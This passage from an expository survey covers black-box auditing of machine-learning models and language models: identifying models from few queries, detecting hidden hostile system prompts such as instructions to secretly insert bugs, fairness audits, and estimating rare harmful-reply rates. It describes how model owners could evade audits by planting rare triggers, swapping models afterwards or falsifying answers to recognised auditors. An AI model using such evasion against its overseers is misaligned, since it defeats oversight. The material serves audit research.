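| SQuAD (reading) | 0.89–0.96 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.69–0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.70–0.90 | 0.70–0.87 | 0.78–0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72–0.96 | 0.84–0.95 | 0.66–0.70 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 0.60–0.75 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.59–0.65 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.53–0.54 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.54–0.62 |
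| DHate (hate speech) | 0.79–0.86 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.74–0.75 |

On the two benchmarks with free-form answers, follow-up questions beat the white-box predictors for all three Llama models. On the other five, the better white-box predictor won in 10 of 15 cases. Anyone with white-box access can ask the follow-up questions too, so the cases where those questions won don't mean that a model's internals contain less information than its answers. Sam and colleagues tried mathematics and programming problems only with the GPT models, and the scores were between 0.68 and 0.79.

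Five to ten follow-ups give most of the benefit. On SQuAD with the 8-billion-parameter model, they gave about 0.90, compared with 0.95 for all 50. The user needs more queries when the vendor hides probabilities. Estimating 50 probabilities from 20 samples each would take 1,000 queries for every answer the user wants to check.

A classifier can use the same numbers to detect a hostile system prompt, meaning hostile instructions that the operator gives the model and the user doesn't see. A linear classifier distinguished GPT models instructed to answer BoolQ questions wrongly from normal copies with 87% and 93% accuracy. Accuracy was 99% and 100% when the instructions were to secretly insert bugs into code and otherwise behave normally. These instructions were blunt, though. One of them, "You are a harmful AI system", cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on BoolQ from 87% to 32%. Sam and colleagues also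 don't report testing a classifier on a hostile prompt that was absent from its training examples.

### Finding the informative queries

The table in the eight-model example shows which questions are useful, but with real models the learner has to find them. *Identifying Efficient Queries for Black-Box Model Classification*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to do this, and Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) describe it in full in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. The learner has a collection of models with known labels, such as "trained on sensitive data" or "not", and wants to label a new one.

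Let d²(f, f′; q) measure how much models f and f′ differ in their answers to query q. The discriminative factorization splits this difference into r parts:

$$d^2(f,f';q)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f').$$

Each part is a direction in which models can differ. φ is the size of the difference between the two models in that direction, and α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the query reveals it. Q4 in the eight-model example has α = 0 in every direction.

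For each direction, some share of the available queries has α = 0. Let ρ be the largest such share. The chance that m random queries all miss a given direction is then at most ρ^m, and the chance that they miss any direction is at most

$$r\,\rho^m.$$

If the queries miss none and the learner has enough labelled models, some classifier can do better than chance. For r = 1 and ρ = 0.69, ten queries reduce the risk of a miss to below 2.5%.

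To estimate r and ρ, the learner does the following:

1. Put a trial set of queries to all the labelled models, and use a text-embedding program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Build a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models, where each entry measures how different the two answers are.
3. Compute the singular values. The number that stand out from the rest is the estimate of r. When r is 1, the matching singular vector gives each query's α, up to a scaling factor.
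4. Sort the queries into a group with α near zero and a group with larger values. The share in the near-zero group is the estimate of ρ, and the learner draws queries for new models from the other group.

Helm and colleagues tried this on three auditing tasks and estimated r = 1 for each. The table gives the accuracy of one standard classifier using queries they wrote to be relevant. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

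| What the auditor is looking for | Models | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political material in the training data | 100 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| A hidden instruction to favour natural, time-tested approaches | 100 versions of Ministral 8B | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Access to a company's restricted documents | 120 versions of Ministral 8B | 83% | 99% | 100% |

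The automatic selection saved the most queries on the restricted-documents task. The error was close to zero after ten queries from the group it rated informative, but still above 10% after about 20 from the other group.

On all three tasks, the queries that the researchers had written to be relevant did better than those selected automatically. The automatic selection put only about 70% of queries in the intended group, where chance would be 50%. One likely reason is that the calculation never uses the labels, so it favours queries on which the models differ for any reason. The ICML abstract's claim that the selected queries "reproduce oracle query selection", meaning selection by someone who knows which queries are relevant, holds only for the ranking. The group rated informative did better than a random mixture, which did better than the group rated uninformative.

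The formula also poorly predicts how many queries an accurate answer takes. The estimate of ρ was lowest for the hidden instruction, at 0.41, which suggests that five queries are enough, but with five relevant queries the classifier was right 67% of the time. The bound guarantees only that better-than-chance accuracy is possible, because it accounts for whether a query carries any signal but not how much.

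These methods reduce only the number of queries to the new model. Testing 100 labelled models with 200 queries each takes 20,000 queries before the first audit, so the total falls only if there are many models to audit. Extra queries also can't make up for a lack of labelled models. In a simulation with ten directions and 100 labelled models, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how many queries the learner made, because there were 1,024 possible combinations of traits.

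### Predicting scores for an unfamiliar family

The models in each of those audits were versions of a single base model. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, set a harder test. They used the stored answers of about 95 models to predict a new model's benchmark score, leaving out every model from the same family. Their method places models on a map so that those with similar answers are close together, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's score from its position. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the average errors in percentage points were:

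| Queries to the new model | Prediction from the map | Score on those queries alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 35.3 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 64 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

Using the other models' average score as the prediction, which takes no queries, gave an error of 23.4. Other models' records therefore help a lot when the learner can make only a few queries, but by 64 queries the new model's own results predict its score much better. On a medical exam, however, the map was still slightly more accurate at 64 queries.

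A better choice of questions can reduce the error further. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) add one question at a time, favoring questions that reveal a lot about the total score and overlap little with those already chosen. Q5 in the eight-model example would fail the second condition once the learner had asked Q1. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, the method predicted full scores better than previous methods, but it did poorly when there were very few earlier models.

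*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts a model's benchmark scores from its known scores on entire benchmarks, each of which can take hundreds of queries. For 27 models, using only data on models released earlier, the median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error in predicting unknown scores, because known scores count as errors of zero, which account for ten of the 21 errors for a model with 21 recorded scores. Predictions were worse when no other model had a similar pattern of scores and when the comparison models were older.

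### When the new model is different

Suppose the vendor in the eight-model example is really selling a ninth model. Each of the eight possible patterns of answers to Q1, Q2 and Q3 belongs to a known model, so the learner will mistake the ninth model for one of the eight. The learner can't detect this mistake from the three answers, but asking more questions may reveal it. If the learner has settled on model B and asks ten more questions, a model that picks each answer by coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching B on all ten. But a copy of B with one altered answer among thousands will almost always match on all ten.

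A new system prompt usually has a limited effect. Parikh asked 31 questions twice each and identified 98% of models that had no system prompt, 89% of those told "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% of those given a made-up persona. Sam and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be "helpful and cautious" barely changed its follow-up probabilities. But Parikh cites another team's finding that one sentence about tone cut a score for detecting copied models from 0.978 to 0.547. Customers also can't always tell that a prompt is there. Parikh's one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so something had added a long text to it.

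There is less evidence on new training methods. When Sam and colleagues trained their predictor on one Llama 3 model and used it on the next larger one, it scored 0.84 and 0.83 on SQuAD, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 when trained on the larger model itself. These models belong to one family. Changing the benchmark could lower the score more. For the largest model, a predictor trained on Natural Questions scored 0.79 on SQuAD, and using only the question "Do you think your answer is correct?" scored 0.78.

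The theory behind the discriminative factorization assumes that the new model is a random draw from the same population as the labelled ones, which isn't true of a model trained in a new way. The available records aren't a random sample either. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that the set of benchmarks a model is tested on is related to its developer, release date and expected performance. Any method that copies the score of the most similar known model will underestimate a model much stronger than all its predecessors, because the prediction can't exceed the best score on record.

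None of these experiments includes a model designed to look ordinary under the standard questions. The closest is the prompt that told GPT models to insert bugs but otherwise behave normally. However, the classifier had seen examples of the same prompt, and the follow-up questions came after coding tasks, where the instruction was active. A developer could take a well-known model and add a trigger that none of the usual questions contains. The modified model's answers would put it right next to the original on any map, and its predicted benchmark score would probably be accurate. Even with many labelled models that had the same trigger, the learner would still have to submit a query that sets it off. If one query in a million does, ρ is 0.999999, and the formula that gave ten queries for the restricted documents gives about 3.7 million.

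## Verifying a property without learning the whole model

Someone who has to approve a model often needs to check only one claim about it. A lender might claim that its model always follows a certain kind of rule, that one applicant's refusal depended on only five facts, or that the model approves men and women at nearly the same rate. Black-box checking can sometimes settle a claim about sequences of inputs before the learner has found the whole machine. The reduction in queries can be much larger for a fixed function, where a few dozen or a few hundred may be enough even if the model has thousands of features.

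### Testing a claim about every input

A single exception makes a claim about every input false, so checking such a claim exactly faces the single-exception problem. Property testing is an easier task. A function is ε-far from a property if it differs from every function with the property on at least a fraction ε of inputs. With high probability, a property tester must accept any function that has the property and reject any function that is ε-far from it. If the function lacks the property but is not ε-far from it, either answer is correct.

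Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, list conjunctions, decision trees and linear classifiers among the kinds of rule for which testing can take fewer queries than learning. The best-known tester is for linear functions, and Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced it in 1990. Here a linear function is a parity, like the one in the section on language models. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the features on some list are on, and 0 otherwise. For two inputs x and y, write x ⊕ y for the input whose features are on where exactly one of x and y has them on. Every parity satisfies f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y), which the tester checks at random:

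1. Pick x and y at random, independently of each other.
2. Query x, y and x ⊕ y.
3. Reject the model if f(x) ⊕ f(y) differs from f(x ⊕ y).
4. Otherwise start again with a new pair, and accept the model after a fixed number of successful trials.

Suppose the model outputs 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both on. If x has only feature 1 on and y has only feature 2 on, the model outputs 0 on each but 1 on x ⊕ y, so the trial fails. Only those two features matter, and six of the 16 combinations of their values in x and y make the trial fail. In seven trials, or 21 queries, at least one therefore fails about 96% of the time, however many other features the model has.

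Mihir Bellare and co-authors later gave a short proof that covers every function. For each list S, let c_S be the share of inputs on which the model agrees with the parity of S, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the chance of passing one trial is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_S c_S^3\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max_S c_S .$$

If the nearest parity is at distance ε, the largest c_S is 1 − 2ε, so the chance of passing each trial is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, 59 trials bring the chance of accepting a function that is ε-far below 5%, for the same reason that 59 messages were enough for the spam filter. At three queries per trial, the total is 177 queries, regardless of how many features the model has.

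Finding out which parity the model computes would take one query per feature. Testing takes fewer queries because the tester chooses a third input that is related to the first two. Random examples can't replace these chosen queries, because almost any set of answers fits some parity until the tester has about as many examples as there are features.

The tester will almost always accept a parity that someone has altered on a single input. But if a model is within 5% of some parity, the tester can find that parity's output on any input x, even an altered one, by picking a random r and computing f(r) ⊕ f(x ⊕ r). Each query is random on its own, so it has at most a 5% chance of hitting an exception, and the result is right at least 90% of the time. The tester can repeat this a few times, take the majority result, and compare it with the model's own answer on x. This exposes an exception on any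 input the tester checks, but doesn't help the tester choose which inputs to check.

### Learning with a check on the inputs

Distance in these tests gives every input equal weight, but the inputs a model receives in use may be distributed very differently. Many learning methods have a similar limitation, because they guarantee accuracy only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the uniform one. In testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed in 2023, the learner receives random examples and either outputs a hypothesis or rejects the distribution. If the distribution is as assumed, the learner must output a hypothesis. Any hypothesis it outputs must have an error within ε of the best candidate's, even if the distribution is not as assumed. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

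Membership queries can greatly reduce computation when the learner can assume the input distribution. If all inputs are equally likely and the best candidates depend on only k of n features, the learning time with queries grows as 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n. Researchers believe it must grow as n^Ω(k) with random examples alone, because the learner in effect has to search through sets of k features.

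*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2026) proves that queries lose this advantage when the learner must also check the distribution. If a learner with queries can testably learn a class in time t, then an ordinary learner can learn it from random examples on the same distribution in time polynomial in t. So testable learning is infeasible, even with queries, wherever ordinary learning from random examples is infeasible.

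Their proof uses the testable learner to detect whether a set of labels contains any pattern. In the simplest case, the labels on some random examples either come from a candidate function or are coin tosses:

1. Make up a random function g by tossing a coin for each input, and answer all the learner's queries according to g.
2. Give the learner only the examples whose labels happen to match g.
3. If the labels were coin tosses, this discards half the examples without regard to the input, so the rest still follow the original distribution. The learner has to output a hypothesis, and it will be wrong about half the time.
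4. If the labels came from a candidate, that candidate fits every remaining example. The learner must either output an accurate hypothesis or reject the distribution, which the filtering may have distorted.

The learner's behaviour shows which case holds, even though the answers to its queries were made up. An earlier result shows how to turn any such detector into a learning method, and this one needs only random examples.

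The theorem is about computing time rather than the number of queries, and it compares testable learning with ordinary learning, which can be easier. For monotone functions with uniform inputs, the number of examples needed is exponential in n for testable learning but roughly 2^√n for ordinary learning. Queries might therefore speed up testable learning, though Lange and Qiao conjecture that the speedup is at most polynomial.

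### Certificates for one decision

A rejected loan applicant may want to know which facts determined the decision. A certificate for an input is a set of its features that, held fixed, forces the model's answer whatever values the other features take. The certificate complexity of a model, C, is the smallest number such that every input has a certificate with at most C features.

Finding a certificate is easiest if the model is monotone, meaning that switching a feature on never turns a yes into a no. A lender's model might be monotone if every feature is a point in the applicant's favour, such as a steady job. An auditor can check a proposed certificate for an approval with one query, switching off every feature outside the certificate. If the model still approves, it will approve whatever values those features take. For an arbitrary model with 1,000 features, confirming a five-feature certificate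 could take 2^995 queries.

To find a certificate for an approval, the auditor can reuse a step from Angluin's method for learning several conjunctions. The auditor switches off each feature in turn and leaves it off if the model still approves. One pass, of at most n queries, is enough, because a feature that is necessary for approval when many others are on is still necessary when fewer of them are on.

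The result is a minimal certificate, from which the auditor can't remove any feature. For a monotone model, a minimal certificate never has more than C features. An applicant who has only the features in the certificate is also approved, and that approval has a certificate of at most C features. Because the model is monotone, this second certificate only needs to include features that are on, all of which are in the original. If it were smaller than the original, the auditor could have removed a feature from the original. Refusals work the same way with on and off exchanged.

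In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) prove that no method that changes one feature at a time can do much better than n queries, even when a single feature determines the output. If that feature is one of 1,000, such a method has at most a 10% chance of identifying it after 100 queries. Their method starts with no features and adds influential ones, which it finds by querying random inputs. It adjusts the share of features that are on so that the model outputs yes about half the time, which makes the features easiest to tell apart. The method takes O(C⁸ log n) queries.

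Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, replace the random inputs with binary search. Suppose an applicant has all 1,000 features, and the model approves whenever features 200 and 700 are both on:

1. The auditor looks for the smallest s such that the model approves with only features 1 to s on. Binary search finds s = 700 in about ten queries, so feature 700 goes into the certificate.
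2. With only feature 700 on, the model refuses, so the certificate isn't finished.
3. The auditor keeps feature 700 on and repeats the search among features 1 to 699. This finds feature 200 in about ten more queries.
4. With only features 200 and 700 on, the model approves, so they form a certificate.

Each search adds a feature that the certificate can't do without, so there are at most C searches. Leaving out constants and using base-2 logarithms, the bounds for n = 1,000 and C = 5 are:

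| Method | Growth in queries | n = 1,000, C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin | n | 1,000 |
| Blanc and colleagues | C⁸ log n | 3.9 million |
| Gupta and Manoj | C log n | 50 |

The bound of Blanc and colleagues falls below n only for models with more than about nine million features. Gupta and Manoj show that the binary search takes C(log₂ n + 1) queries in total, or about 55 here. No method can do much better, because if the model is a conjunction of five unknown features, there are about 8.25 trillion possible lists, each needing a different certificate, which gives an information bound of 43 queries.

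If the model returns a score instead of yes or no, the auditor can run the search twice, once to guarantee that the score doesn't fall and once to guarantee that it doesn't rise. The combined certificate has at most 2C features.

### What happens without monotonicity

If the model isn't guaranteed to be monotone, the number of queries can grow exponentially with C. Blanc and colleagues consider a model that outputs yes only when C secret features all have particular secret values. Most applicants get a no, and a certificate for that no must include one of the secret features. But a query with random values has only a 2^(−C) chance of getting a yes, and until the auditor sees a yes, they have almost no information about which features matter. With a million features and C = 20, an auditor who makes 100,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of finding a certificate of 20 or fewer features.

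About 2^C · C · log n random examples are enough for any model, so the number of features, n, has little effect on how many are needed. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 features takes about 1,600 examples if C = 5, but 209 million if C = 20.

A small C is a strong assumption because it rules out rare triggers. If every input has a certificate of at most five features and the model gives each answer at least once, then it must give each answer on at least 1/32 of all inputs. A model that outputs yes only when 40 particular features are all on, for example, has a C of at least 40.

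Monotonicity is just as important, but certificate queries can't confirm it, and a property test can check it only up to some tolerance. A certificate that fixes five features covers one input in 32, or about 3%. A model could therefore contradict that certificate on nearly a third of the inputs it covers and still be within 1% of a monotone function.

Some explanation methods allow such errors by design. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed anchors, which are sets of features that determine the model's answer for most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. An anchor can be much shorter than a certificate, but it doesn't guarantee the decision for any particular applicant.

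Even for a monotone model, finding the shortest certificate for one applicant can be infeasible. Gupta and Manoj describe a model that approves anyone with more than k features and refuses anyone with fewer. Among applicants with exactly k features, it approves only those with one secret combination. Suppose k is 5 and an applicant has all 1,000 features. Any six features are a certificate, and the binary search finds one easily. The secret five are a certificate that is one feature shorter, but finding them at least half the time takes more than four trillion queries.

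White-box access doesn't remove this difficulty for models in general. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method with an NP oracle can even estimate the size of the smallest certificate to within a factor of almost n, given a complete description of the model. If the model isn't monotone, removing features one by one until no more can be removed may also leave a certificate exponentially larger than C.

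### Comparing approval rates

Many discrimination audits concern an average over a population. The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates between two groups,

$$\mu=\Pr[\text{approve}\mid\text{group 1}]-\Pr[\text{approve}\mid\text{group 0}],$$

where the applicants come from a stated distribution. The simplest audit submits m random applicants from each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other. The standard error is at most √(1/(2m)), so about 770 applicants per group give the gap to within five percentage points, 95% of the time. That is 1,540 queries in total. A margin of one percentage point takes 25 times as many, or about 38,000. The numbers don't depend on how many features the model has or how it works.

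An auditor who knows more about the model can sometimes use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Yan and Zhang study linear classifiers, which approve everyone on one side of a flat boundary, when each group's d features follow a known Gaussian distribution. The auditor uses binary search to find where the boundary crosses each axis, then calculates both approval rates without further queries. By their formula, this method needs about 560 queries for ten features and a margin of one percentage point. For 1,000 features it needs about 90,000, which is more than random sampling needs. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can use fewer queries than the better of these two.

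The advantage of adaptive queries disappears if the model class is expressive enough. A class with VC dimension d has d inputs on which its members can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the applicants are those d inputs, the auditor can't use the answer for one to predict the answers for the others, and so has no reason to prefer any next query. Yan and Zhang prove that for d of at least 1,600 and a margin ε of at most 1/40, an auditor needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries in the worst case. Once d exceeds 1/ε², this matches random sampling up to a constant. For a margin of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000, and a neural network with a million weights can easily have a VC dimension above that.

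The auditor has to choose applicants at random to keep the number of queries small. Suppose group 1 has n applicants, the model can treat each of them in any way, and it refuses everyone in group 0. A small random sample estimates the gap to within 0.25 with 90% probability, however large n is. An auditor who follows a fixed, non-random procedure needs more than n/2 queries for the same margin, because a model could refuse everyone the procedure checks and approve everyone else.

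Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to measure the gap without revealing enough to copy the model. The auditor submits one applicant from each group and sees only the difference between the two outputs. A difference of zero could mean that the model approved both or refused both. The average difference over random pairs equals the gap, whatever way the auditor pairs the applicants. For an adaptive version of this audit, leaving out constants, they prove an upper bound of

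$$\frac{D+\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries, where D is a measure of how complex the class of possible comparisons is, similar to the VC dimension. For D = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,440. With a very expressive class, D is large and the saving disappears again.

### Changing the model after the audit

An accurate audit describes only the model that answered the queries. Yan and Zhang consider an owner who replaces the model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers on every audited input, since the auditor could repeat those queries, but it can otherwise be any model in the class. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is still within ε of the property's true value after any such change.

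Guarding against an owner who changes the model after the audit can take far more queries than estimating the gap in approval rates between two groups once. Suppose a model refuses everyone, and group 1 has 1,000 applicants. An auditor who queries a random 100 of them correctly estimates that the gap is zero. The owner then switches to a model that approves only the other 900, which raises the gap to 0.9 without contradicting any audited answer.

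The best manipulation-proof strategy resembles exact identification but can stop earlier. Let V be the set of candidates that fit the answers so far, and V[x, y] the set that remains if the model answers y on input x. The number of further queries needed in the worst case is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all gaps in } V \text{ lie within } 2\varepsilon \text{ of each other}\\[2pt] 1+\min_x\max_y \mathrm{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

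The auditor can stop with many candidates remaining, provided they all have nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic strategy needs fewer queries than this one, but also that even approximating the number needed is computationally intractable. Their randomised method comes within logarithmic factors of that number, if the auditor can repeatedly train models to fit chosen answers.

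Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that such cleverness is useless if the owner can deploy any function at all. Let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. The possible gaps after the audit then span a range of exactly

$$2-(a_1+a_0).$$

The auditor's choice of applicants makes no difference, so random sampling is as good as any other strategy. The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and checking 10% of each group only narrows this range from 2 to 1.8. To narrow it to 0.1, the auditor would have to check 95% of each group.

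Real models can't compute every function, so Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 configurations of linear models, small neural networks and decision-tree methods on three datasets, auditing 10% of each dataset. With linear models, the owner could change the gap only a little on the two larger datasets. With the most flexible models, the owner could still move the gap across almost its whole range on two of the three datasets.

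Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, work out how much wider an owner can always make the gap. Let N be the number of people whose answers the owner would want to change, namely those the model refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other. If the auditor checks B people and the larger group has s members, the owner can widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s}.$$

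Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the model approves 600 in one and 500 in the other. The gap is 0.1, and N is 400 + 500 = 900. After an audit of 300 people, the owner can widen the gap by at least 0.6, to at least 0.7. This assumes the auditor queries only people whose answers the owner would want to change. A random sample of 300 would include about 135 of them, and the owner could then widen the gap by about 0.77. If the audit must include equal numbers from each group and estimate the original gap to within 0.05, the owner can widen the gap by at least about 0.73.

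These figures also assume that the owner can deploy any model that fits the audited answers. When Verma and colleagues restricted the owner to logistic regression or a neural network, the gap widened by less than the formula predicts. Larger audits reduced the owner's freedom to change the model but did not eliminate it.

### Protecting an audit

The bounds on later changes apply to an auditor who only repeats old questions. A fresh random sample would reveal a gap of 0.7 within a few dozen queries, so regular audits at unannounced times could catch such changes, provided the owner can't recognise the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what came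 up.

An owner who recognises the audit can leave the model alone and falsify a few answers. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide an excess gap of one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues propose to hide which people the auditor is checking:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a large set of candidates, say 2,000 people.
2. The owner records the model's answers for all of them and commits to the list cryptographically.
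3. The auditor retrieves 400 answers using private information retrieval, a technique that returns entries from a database without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 answers.

The auditor also includes a few canaries, people for whom the auditor already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. A false answer on a canary exposes the owner. If there are five canaries and the owner has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, an owner who changes two answers out of 400 in an ordinary audit has a 2% chance of being caught.

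With the hidden audit, the owner can pass 95% of the time by changing 220 of the 2,000 answers, if the permitted gap is large enough for a correction of that size, but the risk of discovery is then about 37%. The theorem shows that 220 changes are enough, though the owner may need fewer. Changing ten answers would bring the gap among all 2,000 candidates down to the limit, and the owner would pass about half the time, with the same 2% risk as in an ordinary audit. The protocol therefore protects best against owners who need to be nearly certain of passing. On real datasets, it often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection, but when one group made up only 8% of the candidates, that chance stayed very small even with 50 canaries.

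Other remedies need more help from the owner or more trust in someone else. Zero-knowledge proofs let an owner prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, and one scheme checks fairness on the data the model receives while in use. These proofs can take a lot of computation. Secure hardware can guarantee which program is running, if the auditor trusts the manufacturer. Ajarra and Basu also have a version of their audit that works when the owner falsifies some answers, as long as the chance of a false answer stays below one half.

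### What each check relies on

The table compares one example of each kind of claim.

| Claim | What keeps the number of queries small | Example | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes a parity | Tolerance for exceptions on up to 5% of inputs | Any number of features | 177 |
| Certain features forced this decision | A monotone model with short certificates | 1,000 features, C = 5 | about 55 |
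| The approval gap has a certain size | A fixed model and a fixed distribution of applicants | Margin of five percentage points | about 1,540 |

If a developer plants a single exception in a model, the parity test will almost certainly still accept the model, as the test's definition allows. The estimated gap will still be accurate unless the exception covers a large share of applicants. But a certificate can become false, because the model may no longer be monotone, and the 55 queries would probably not reveal the change.

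## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

About 1,540 queries are enough to measure a gap in approval rates to within five percentage points. That margin is useless for a failure that happens once in a million uses, because an estimate of zero would also fall within it. For rare behaviours, the number of queries needed depends mainly on how rare they are.

### The cost of seeing a failure once

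Suppose a model fails on a fraction ε of uses, and each test is an independent draw from the same distribution as real use. The chance that n tests all miss the failure is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn). To see the failure at least once with probability 1 − η, a tester therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a probability of 95%, ln 20 is about 3, so the tester needs about 30,000. The 59 messages that were enough for the spam filter came from the same calculation with ε = 0.05.

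Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than seeing one failure. For a failure rate ε and n tests, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(εn), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about a million tests.

The formula also works in reverse. If m tests are all clean, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

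$$\frac{3}{m},$$

because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. A thousand clean tests give an upper limit of 0.3%.

If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a thousand tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. A thousand clean tests would give the developer 95% confidence only that a billion uses will produce fewer than about three million failures on average. To lower that limit to one failure at the same confidence, the developer would need about three billion clean tests, three times the number of uses. A billion uses is a realistic volume. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day.

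Developers often report a clean result as a rate of zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the 3/m rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

A better analysis of the same failure-free record can't lower the limit. A model that fails at rate ε has probability (1 − ε)^n of showing no failures in n independent queries, and its record is then identical to that of a model that never fails. To lower the limit, the tester has to assume something about how failures are distributed or look at more than the model's outputs.

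### Rare inputs and rare replies

A model with a failure rate of one in a million might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on any other, or it might fail on any prompt, but only in one reply out of a million. If each test takes one reply to a new prompt, the two kinds of model look the same, and the 3/m rule applies to both.

The two models behave differently when someone repeats a prompt. A thousand replies from the first model to the same prompt are no more informative than one. The second model has a new chance of failing each time it replies, so a user who keeps asking will eventually see a failure.

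*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows the behaviour. The overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all the prompts users send.

Many prompts that look safe have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several open models. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply rose to 74.0% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo.

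Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies 63% of the time. But if the judge was equally reliable for every model, the result for Olmo implies that it wrongly flagged at most about one reply in 50,000. Mistakes at that rate could account for no more than about 18% of the requests to Llama.

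### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer who tries 1,000 prompts once each may see no failures at all. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by measuring the elicitation probability of each. They then use the highest values to predict how high the probability will go among many more prompts:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
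3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share S of test prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, S runs from 1/1,000 to 10/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has −ln p = 16 and the worst in 1,000 has −ln p = 8. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −ln p again:

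| Number of prompts | −ln p of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |

Although none of the 1,000 test prompts fails more than once in 3,000 tries, the developer can expect a prompt that fails about once in seven.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores belong to this family by analogy with the way a language model's error falls during training. They don't prove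 this, but they check the forecasts against data.

For most of these checks, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that a Claude model would give one particular harmful answer, calculating it directly from the model's token probabilities. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, up to 900 times as many.

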